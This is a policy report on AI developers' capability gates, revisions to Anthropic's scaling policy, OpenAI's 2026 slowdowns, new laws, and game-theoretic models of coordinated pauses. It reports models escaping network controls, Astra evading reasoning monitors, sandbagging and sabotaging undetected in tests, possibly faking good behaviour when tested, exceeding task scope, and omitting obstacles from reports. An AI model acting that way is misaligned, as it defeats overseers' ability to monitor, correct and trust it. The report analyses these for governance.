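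The override figures also show why the judge should be independent. At OpenAI, the leaders who can reject the safety group's recommendation are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety. Outside review helps, but it gives the public less assurance when the company can veto publication, even if it never does. METR reports that Anthropic had this right over METR's review, though it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove only sensitive information. A stronger arrangement would let the outside judge choose some of the tests, see the raw results and decide whether the model has passed.

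A gate also has to change as people learn more. Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat interfaces. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. A policy that nobody could revise would not have covered much of the danger from such systems. But a developer that raises a threshold after a model has crossed it has in effect overridden the gate, and the loss is the same as the one in the table.

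The rules for revision can make a gate easier to tighten than to loosen. A developer should be able to tighten a gate at once, as OpenAI did when it extended its monitoring in August 2026. Before loosening one, it could be required to publish its reasons, get the outside judge's consent and wait a fixed period. The looser rule should then apply only to models whose tests haven't yet begun. This delays one useful model if the old condition was a mistake, but it prevents a company under pressure to launch from loosening a gate to let a failed model through.

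## What became of the gates AI developers wrote

Anthropic published the first capability gates for AI in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Each company can rewrite its own conditions, so the best evidence on whether companies keep to their gates comes from cases where a model got close to one.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and required the company to have the matching safeguards in place once a model reached a certain level of ability. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. In February 2026, Anthropic explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. The policy therefore bound the company to later gates before it had written most of their conditions.

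Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI reads this as implying that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic's pause commitment had an exception that, in version 1.0, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the exception much wider by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. That situation is close to ordinary competition. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote,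 and many people took the pause commitment to be unconditional.

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after a year and found small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, so that testers wouldn't have to rush. This may well have produced better tests, but it was also easier than meeting the original schedule.

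### The gate that Anthropic met

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3, which tightened its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

Karnofsky, who worked on the policy inside Anthropic and led the later rewrite, thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like it. Engineers have to build a good classifier, fit it into the systems that serve customers, and keep it fast and cheap to run. Someone has to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks and decide who gets an exemption. Other companies that sell access to the model have to run the same protections. The people involved report to different managers and disagree about what is dangerous. A published requirement backed by the company's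 leaders gave them a shared goal.

This is an insider's judgement, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without the policy. Some other companies built similar classifiers, but they might have done so without Anthropic's example. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The security half of ASL-3 is a weaker example. Anthropic's standard for protecting model weights had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but some employees had believed the standard was meant to stop even a skilled colleague with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky considers that goal unrealistic for the time available. That may be right, but a company can meet almost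 any security requirement if it excludes the attackers it can't stop.

The requirement still led Anthropic to limit how much data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that such projects drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

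### The gate that moved

Anthropic had other gates for models that could automate AI research. The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with unacceptable goals and explained how the company had dealt with them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, relying mainly on the survey of 16 employees that METR criticised. Anthropic conceded that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Although it had placed the model below the threshold, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised at an earlier launch.

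Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The remaining threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic had previously used this definition for its higher threshold. The company no longer commits to making an affirmative case, and instead recommends that every developer produce a "strong argument" at that point.

Anthropic did not strictly override the old threshold, because it had not found that any model had crossed it. But the company changed the condition just when it was struggling to say whether the condition applied. Its reports on sabotage cover much of what an affirmative case would have covered, but work can continue even if they don't conclude that the risk is acceptable.

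### What replaced the pause commitment

| | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses, unless the exception applies | No commitment to pause |
| Safeguards beyond ASL-3 | Required of Anthropic, mostly undefined | Mostly recommended for the whole industry |
| Protection of weights against state-backed thieves | Required at higher levels of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
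| Effect of rivals | Start high, go lower if rivals do less | Start lower, go higher if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |

The last row shows a change in the default. Anthropic had to justify doing less than its stated safeguards under the old policy, but now someone has to find a reason for it to do more.

Anthropic is still committed to keeping ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost. If it goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models already pose much of the same danger, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report containing this argument.

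Anthropic now relies mainly on two kinds of document in place of the pause commitment. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's public models and from any internal ones that add significantly to it. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments but publicly grades itself on. One early goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security. Anthropic had done so by 2 April, less than six weeks after the rewrite, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. These later goals will be a better test, because starting research on extreme security is far easier than achieving it.

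In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company is. In this report's terms, Anthropic has moved from a gate with an exception to a deferral with regular reporting, since it may still stop but has no rule for when it must.

Version 3.2 gave the trust its powers over outside review. Version 3.3, the latest as of July 2026, took effect on 26 May and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said the revised threshold would better match the danger it was worried about. In June, it judged, with uncertainty, that Mythos 5 fell below that threshold. The new wording may be more accurate, but because Anthropic changed it only a few weeks before a close decision, outsiders need to know how Mythos 5 would have been classified under the old wording.

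### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it appeared, and regards it as a correction of design flaws. He thinks the main flaw was that Anthropic had set its requirements by asking what would keep the risk low, without asking what the company could achieve.

The answers to both questions were close enough for ASL-3 but far apart for the higher levels. At those levels, Anthropic would have had to protect its weights against the best-resourced states, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, calls its own highest security standard "currently not possible" and expects that developers would need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to comply in time except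 to pause, possibly for years, or to restrict the models so tightly that the effect would be the same.

A requirement like this didn't produce urgency. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security a little each month and hope the threshold was still some way off. Karnofsky compares the new roadmap to trying to run a personal best, which makes most people faster than chasing a world record would.

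The distant requirement also gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions, but he did feel the pressure.

The third reason is the "grey zone" Anthropic found, a wide gap in which quick biology tests could show neither that the danger was low nor that it was high. People who designed the early policies had imagined a line that models would visibly cross, early enough to prevent a disaster and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out whether the danger was low or high, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

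Karnofsky argued that a company that paused inside this zone would persuade few people and look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He therefore also rejected leaving the old text alone and using the exception when the time came. In his view, that would have alarmed nobody, and other developers would have learned that a commitment lapses once it becomes inconvenient.

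Karnofsky denies that a voluntary pause was ever a central aim of these policies. On this view, they put pressure on companies mostly because missing a public goal would be embarrassing. Promises about the future are hard to get right, and a bad one can commit a company to work that does little for safety. Karnofsky still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone can specify them in advance.

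These reasons differ in strength. The claim about reachable goals fits what happened with ASL-3. The claim about distorted judgement is believable because it is an admission, but it supports either dropping the requirement or giving the decision to somebody with less to lose. Anthropic mostly dropped the requirement. The grey zone is a good argument against pausing to warn others. It is a weaker argument against pausing to avoid doing harm, because a developer that holds back a dangerous model prevents whatever damage that model would have done, even if nobody else is convinced of the danger. How much this achieves depends on what rivals do next.

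### The charge of broken promises

Critics accused Anthropic of letting people believe it had bound itself. Karnofsky partly agrees, saying Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The company had always been able to revise the policy, but it had gained goodwill from a promise that sounded firmer than the footnote made it. One critic had expected the commitments to weaken and was more troubled that Anthropic now seemed to be leaving the problem to governments.

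GovAI first reacted badly to the rewrite but later came to agree with much of it. In its view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. GovAI prefers the third option because it thinks an honest policy is better than one that nobody will follow. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely.

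GovAI still has substantial objections. The promise to pause gave Anthropic more to lose by releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and publishing a report that acknowledges high risk and justifies the release won't cause the same outcry. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic could also have made easy commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain ability. GovAI adds that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic's argument implies, the company should be campaigning harder for it.

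On the other hand, the policy took a year to change, which is evidence that the commitment was hard to break. The change took a great deal of senior people's time and hurt the company's reputation somewhat. This slowed the revision but did not prevent it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Karnofsky doubted in February 2026 that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Within six months, OpenAI did slow down, for several different reasons:

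| What OpenAI held back | What set it off | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the next models for release | Models under test broke into Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | The break-in and the early findings about Astra | Until 28 August |
| Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity | From 7 August, lifted piece by piece |
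| Training and testing of its strongest models | A model got round the network controls on 20 September | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse alignment results than its predecessor | Cancelled |

Only the restrictions on Astra followed directly from a published gate. According to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), the company's internal rules required it to create stronger safeguards before development could resume. OpenAI moved the work into isolated environments, encrypted the weights more strongly and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. It paused any work that didn't meet the new rules until it did, and gave priority to restarting safety research.

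OpenAI reported that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. Spending on that scale is hard to explain as publicity. But OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, so Karnofsky's doubt about significant slowdowns remains partly justified.

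The two pauses after security failures were responses to accidents, and no gate had required them. ITHome reports that in September a research model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Altman said in August that the company had always intended to act if abilities ran ahead of safety, but that statement does not specify which events would count.

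OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change adds no meaningful risk overall, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It didn't rely on this exception for Astra and said the model met the ordinary standard.

### How the Critical models came out

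To show that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, OpenAI listed the model's better refusals, its good behaviour in tests and a monitor that can stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same document contains the best argument against the release. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that it had told the model to do this and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, replied that a model so aware of being tested might be behaving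 well in order to pass. If so, the two main protections against unauthorised action, testing and monitoring, are weaker together than they look separately, because good test results are reassuring only if the monitors would catch a model that was faking them.

OpenAI withheld the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month later. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its task, and sometimes used outside tools that might be unsafe. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, so it kept most of its investment despite giving up the release.

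GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, with a Critical rating for cybersecurity and a High one for AI self-improvement, the first that OpenAI had given to a model it released. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from the company's system card that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading the monitors.

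Together, these decisions suggest that OpenAI has an unpublished working rule that a new model shouldn't be clearly worse aligned than the last one. Such a rule can stop a bad model, as it seems to have done in September. But it compares each model only with the one before, so small declines could add up, as they do with the self-torturer's device. OpenAI also appears to have treated some kinds of decline as reasons to stop and others as reasons for more monitoring, and an outsider couldn't have predicted which response each kind would get.

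### Restricted access without a gate

In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted group because of the model's hacking abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with OpenAI's later decision to give Astra to businesses first, so they could repair their systems before the model became more widely available.

No threshold in Anthropic's policy seems to have required this. Earlier versions listed cyber operations only as something the company was assessing, and version 3.0 removed the reference weeks before Mythos appeared. GovAI suggests Anthropic may have come to think such operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. So one of the year's most cautious releases came from a decision made at the time. A company can decide later and still act carefully, at least when the danger is easy to see and its best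 customers want the head start.

The case also shows that a developer can write gates only for dangers it expects. Anthropic had focused on weapons and automated research. OpenAI already had a cyber threshold, so it could tell its staff on 7 August which rule applied, whereas Anthropic had to work out from scratch what to do with Mythos.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. GovAI notes that the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach.

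The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out a way to fulfil them. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to define in advance how much risk they will accept, and to go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that limit. This is closer to a gate than either state law, although the developer still writes the condition.

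All three hold a developer to its own text, but none specifies which abilities are too dangerous or which safeguards would be enough. Breaking a promise therefore has more serious consequences, but company lawyers will also notice that a precise promise is now riskier than a vague one.

Both companies have responded by separating their legal obligations from their public commitments. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to its released models. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks from a model evading oversight. OpenAI keeps the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. The strictest gates therefore probably remain in documents that a company can loosen with less legal difficulty. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

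The laws have helped more slowly. Legislators drew on the companies' frameworks to write them, and they find it much easier to require what developers already do. They could therefore make classifiers against biological misuse compulsory, but they are unlikely to require developers to pause as long as no company treats pausing as normal.

thezvi reports that in September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. Such an order would impose a gate judged by an outside party, something neither company has accepted for itself. The case's legal merit is doubtful, and OpenAI responded that it would prefer rules for the whole industry.

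### Why some gates held

| Gate | What became of it | Could the company meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against misuse | Anthropic built them and kept them | Yes, with a lot of work |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security | Anthropic put it in place and narrowed its scope | Mostly |
| Anthropic's lower threshold for automated research | Anthropic removed it as models came close | Probably |
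| Anthropic's ASL-4 and above | Anthropic turned the requirements into recommendations | Not alone, or not in time |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity | OpenAI slowed Astra and added safeguards | Yes, by its own judgement, within a month |

The pattern mostly supports Karnofsky. Companies did substantial work to pass the gates they could pass, and rewrote a requirement that would have stopped them for years.

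The base example shows why a company might do this without being dishonest. In the previous section, a firm that bore a tenth of the harm expected to gain about 13 by releasing a system that had failed its test. Suppose safeguards would make any such system safe, and so worth 100. If each period of delay reduces the value by a tenth, the firm would rather build the safeguards than release the system without them, even if they take 19 periods. If competition halves the value each period, it will wait for two periods but not for three. The firm therefore needs a penalty to keep its word only when the safeguards would take longer than it is willing to wait, and a company's own policy rarely includes one.

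The threshold for automated research doesn't fit so well. Anthropic had just published a long report on sabotage and could probably have written the affirmative case, but it had no clear way to tell whether the threshold had been crossed. It was relying on employees' opinions, while OpenAI had watched Astra break out of a browser and take over an operating system. A test result like that makes it much harder for a company to revise a condition quietly.

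So far, the gates that changed what companies did required safeguards that the companies could feasibly put in place, and the firmest gates had an observable trigger. These gates also require the least sacrifice. OpenAI's delay lasted weeks, and no developer has yet held back a finished, profitable model for a year to comply with a published gate.

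## Rivals, deadlines and when to use a limited delay

Delay here means that a company, or every company in a country, holds back development or deployment. Rivals make delay less valuable, because while one developer holds a model back for a year, another may release a similar one with fewer precautions. Rivals also make a one-sided commitment riskier, because it binds only the developer that made it.

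### What a rival does to the value of waiting

In the base example, waiting to learn is worth 72 and releasing at once is worth 20. Suppose a less careful rival has a similar system with a 30 percent chance of being harmful, compared with 20 percent for the developer's, and might release it untested while the developer waits. Whoever releases first takes the whole market. If the rival releases first, the expected value to society is 0.9 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300) = −18. If the chance of this is *f*, waiting is worth 72 − 90*f*, so it is still better than releasing at once if *f* is below about 58 percent.

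A company that bears only a tenth of any harm is much easier for a rival to pressure into releasing immediately. It values immediate release at 74 and waiting at 72, so without a rival it gives up only 2 by waiting. A 10 percent chance of losing the whole market while it waits raises that loss to about 9.

The example assumes that one release displaces the other. If people will use both systems, the developer's release adds its own dangers to the rival's, and "somebody else will do it" is a much weaker excuse.

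The chance of being overtaken depends on the lead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would still need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for this:

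months to catch up = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of copying to the rival's own research when the leader stops. A rival that is six months behind and gets four fifths of its progress from copying at that point takes about 12 months to catch up, compared with six for a rival that copies nothing, because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows.

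A country can also use its lead badly by making the wrong kind of one-sided commitment. The form of the commitment can matter more than its strictness. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries go at full speed. If the leader alone adopts a monthly limit on risk, the chance rises to 97 percent, even though the leader's own models become safer. The limit slows the leader most near the end, when the models are most dangerous, which lets a rival with weaker safety research catch up. A rule that holds the leader to 5 percent of its computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety throughout lowers the chance to 41 percent.

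Companies in the same country face a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies that each use half of their computing power for capability research, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one company slows to the pace that is best for all three, the others still use 35 percent of theirs, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. If a rule slows all three, the chance falls to 6 percent. Each company counts only its own share of the danger but keeps the whole advantage of arriving early.

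In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if such audits pushed every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the companies would race harder in response.

### Holding back if the other side does

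Gan's model of two countries shows what a conditional promise can add. Each cell of the table gives country A's payoff, then country B's.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A goes ahead | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The payoffs come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two split if neither gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both hold back, 20 percent if one develops it and 40 percent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and holding back subtracts 0.2. If both hold back, for example, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

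If A promises to hold back whatever happens, B does best by going ahead, and A gets 0.6, less than the 1.0 it would get from an open race. If A instead promises to hold back only as long as B does, and B believes it, B gets 2.5 by holding back or 1.0 by going ahead. B therefore holds back, and A also gets 2.5.

An unconditional promise works just as well if B does not want to exploit it. With these payoffs, B will not want to once it thinks that going ahead alone carries more than a 34 percent chance of catastrophe. A government with good evidence of danger may therefore gain by showing it to its rival.

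A conditional promise needs verification because A has to notice when B goes ahead. If B expects to be caught in time with probability *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* to it, so B is better off complying if *q* is at least 32 percent. That threshold is low, but it only makes cheating unprofitable on average, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which in this example costs over three times what either country would pay. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, but in practice a false alarm could restart the race.

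A must also be willing to restart, as it is in the table, where 1.0 is better than 0.6. But if a race is nearly certain to end in disaster, restarting is worse than letting the rival win, and B knows it. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the scenario's 80 percent, A's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

The agreement also gets harder to keep. Computing power goes on growing while both countries hold back, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner:

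| Month of the agreement | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

When there is less time to respond, inspectors must find cheating faster, which costs more. Shortly before month 19, the value of cooperating drops below the 1.0 that each country would get from racing. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until about month 32, but if restarting takes two months, the agreement is worthwhile only until about month 11. If the two countries also check that each does the same amount of safety research, it lasts until about month 25.

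These dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan calls them conditional boundaries, not forecasts. The direction of the results is more reliable. Before a long pause begins, countries that want one should develop cheap ways to inspect chips and data centres, and they should expect to tighten inspection as it goes on. Rivals that are nearly equal need the most inspection. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring.

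### A plan for the whole industry

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in late July, argues that AI may soon automate AI research, that society may need more time, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

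Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier developers by 2 August, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter has such wide support partly because it commits no one to very much. As thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out, the letter asks governments to prepare the option of slowing down and leaves the decision to use it for later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory from Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because they consider a planned response better than a panicked one.

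*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. OpenAI had already argued in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that no single company should decide the pace of AI. But the federal testing body it proposed there would only evaluate models and recommend safeguards. Such a body could tell a government when to slow the industry, but it would have no power to block a release or impose a slowdown itself.

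The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in the week after the letter. It suggests four options for American companies, to adopt roughly in this order:

| Option | What companies must do | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Stop improving frontier models, for instance by using all computing power to serve customers | That no computing power goes to training |
| Minimum shares | Give, say, 70 percent of computing power to customers and 25 percent to published safety research | How each company divides its computing power |
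| Older models for research | Use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months ago to do AI research | Which models do research |
| Monthly risk limit | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below, say, 1 percent a month | The risk itself |

A government would adopt only one of the two middle options. The plan starts with a rule that officials could impose almost at once, then moves to rules that take longer to prepare but let more harmless work continue. Each new stage depends on what inspectors have learned to measure.

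The minimum share for safety comes with a publication requirement because inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. Companies would have to publish everything they do with that share, so one that used it to improve its models would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors. But companies may then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which makes the experiments less useful.

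The AI Futures Project thinks the monthly limit would be the best rule if a government could run it well. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk, and a company could move faster if it had a strong case that this was safe. The rule would also give a company that caught its model sabotaging research a reason to withdraw it, whereas a limit on computing power would only slow the development of the next model. But the estimates would depend on judgement, and companies would press assessors to lower them. The limit is also very loose by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

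Under the plan, the United States would start alone and promise to tighten its limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. These conditions matter most for the monthly limit, because that rule raised the overall danger in Gan's scenario when only the leader followed it.

### A risk limit and a deadline together

A country that paces its companies wants to limit the danger and to finish before a rival overtakes it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both before knowing how well safety research works.

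The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. The danger comes from two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up with every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model that nobody yet understands, and it builds up with every gain in ability. At any moment:

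hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard of the current model and every later one. Slowing down without learning anything raises the risk, because it adds months of state hazard without reducing the step hazard. If safety research achieved nothing, steadily slowing development from 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.

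The risk ceiling limits the hazard to 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The development deadline says that no level of ability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, since by then a rival could have caught up. Development can therefore take at most 30 months. Whether that is long enough follows from four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
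2. Bringing it down to the ceiling means halving it about 5.8 times.
3. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
4. Since 30 months are available, safety research must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the scenario assumes.

If it is less productive than that, no rule makes it possible to keep both promises. More computing power would help little. Moving all computing power to safety research gives that research 20 times its usual share but makes it only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns.

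The 0.57 is a minimum because it leaves no computing power for building the models. Gan therefore looks for a policy that allows both safety research and model building, and calls it "learn, then replay". For the first 12 months, companies put all their computing power into safety research and their models don't advance. Computing power quadruples in that time, so they can then follow the original development path a year late with 12.5 percent of their computing power instead of 50. The rest goes to safety research.

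This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, and the loss comes early because they get nothing until month 30.

| Lowest productivity the regulator has to allow for | Can it promise both? | Five-year services lost |
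|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Gan's results don't settle it | |
| 0.69 | Yes, with all spare computing power in safety research | 13% |
| 1.00 | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning first and some service to customers afterwards | 4.1% |

Better evidence about safety research is therefore valuable even if it doesn't improve the research. A regulator that could rule out the pessimistic cases could offer the same guarantee for about a third of the price.

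The inputs are judgements. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of lead come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose them to illustrate its proposal. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and Gan fitted that number to another judgement in the same example. The policy also relies on early safety lessons still applying to much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless, learning first would make sense only if safety research were more productive than the scenario assumes. Gan also assumes that companies obey and that inspectors can measure the hazard.

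The structure of the argument is more useful than the 8 percent figure, because it shows that a regulator has to decide in advance whether to accept more delay or more danger if safety research is less productive than expected. With a fixed ceiling, the delay grows. At half the assumed productivity, a rule that slows companies whenever they reach the ceiling needs about 25 months of lead, twice what the country has. With fixed shares of computing power, development finishes on time but the danger grows. A gate with no deadline also lets the delay grow, and a country with a close rival may not be able to keep such a gate in place.

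A monthly limit can also sound stricter than it is. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The learn-then-replay policy has a far lower risk because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

### Early or late

A country with a year to spare has to decide when to spend it. In Gan's model, a month of standing still is worth:

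knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead − hazard of the current model

At the start, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe, so a one-month pause removes 0.117 from a total hazard of 1.386. Late in the period, the current model is dangerous and there is less future danger for a pause to reduce. By month 16, a pause at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good. A 12-month pause therefore works best at the start. If companies move their research computing power to safety during that pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.

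The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a later pause could teach more because stronger models may make safety research more productive. Gan tested this by letting productivity triple over the period, and starting the pause immediately was still best. The best start moved substantially, to month 9, only when half of the early knowledge also became useless. Even then the timing made little difference, as the chance of catastrophe was 27 percent with the later pause and 30 percent with the immediate one.

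The AI Futures Project instead prefers to use most of the extra time late in the period, when smarter models can help with both safety research and government. Its case is stronger if today's methods won't carry over to those models. But a country that waits must still have a lead it can give up, and it must act before the danger passes the country's own limit. In Gan's scenario, the danger passes that limit in month 13 if development continues at full speed.

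Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into the military, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. Unused computing power might pile up and cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities when the pause ended.

Critics reply that most of these describe a failed pause, and that a proper one would cover every country and stop the growth of computing power. They concede that a pause in 2023 might have come too early but don't think this applies in 2026. Their main reply is weaker than it looks, because a government can only choose to attempt a pause and should take the likely failures into account when deciding.

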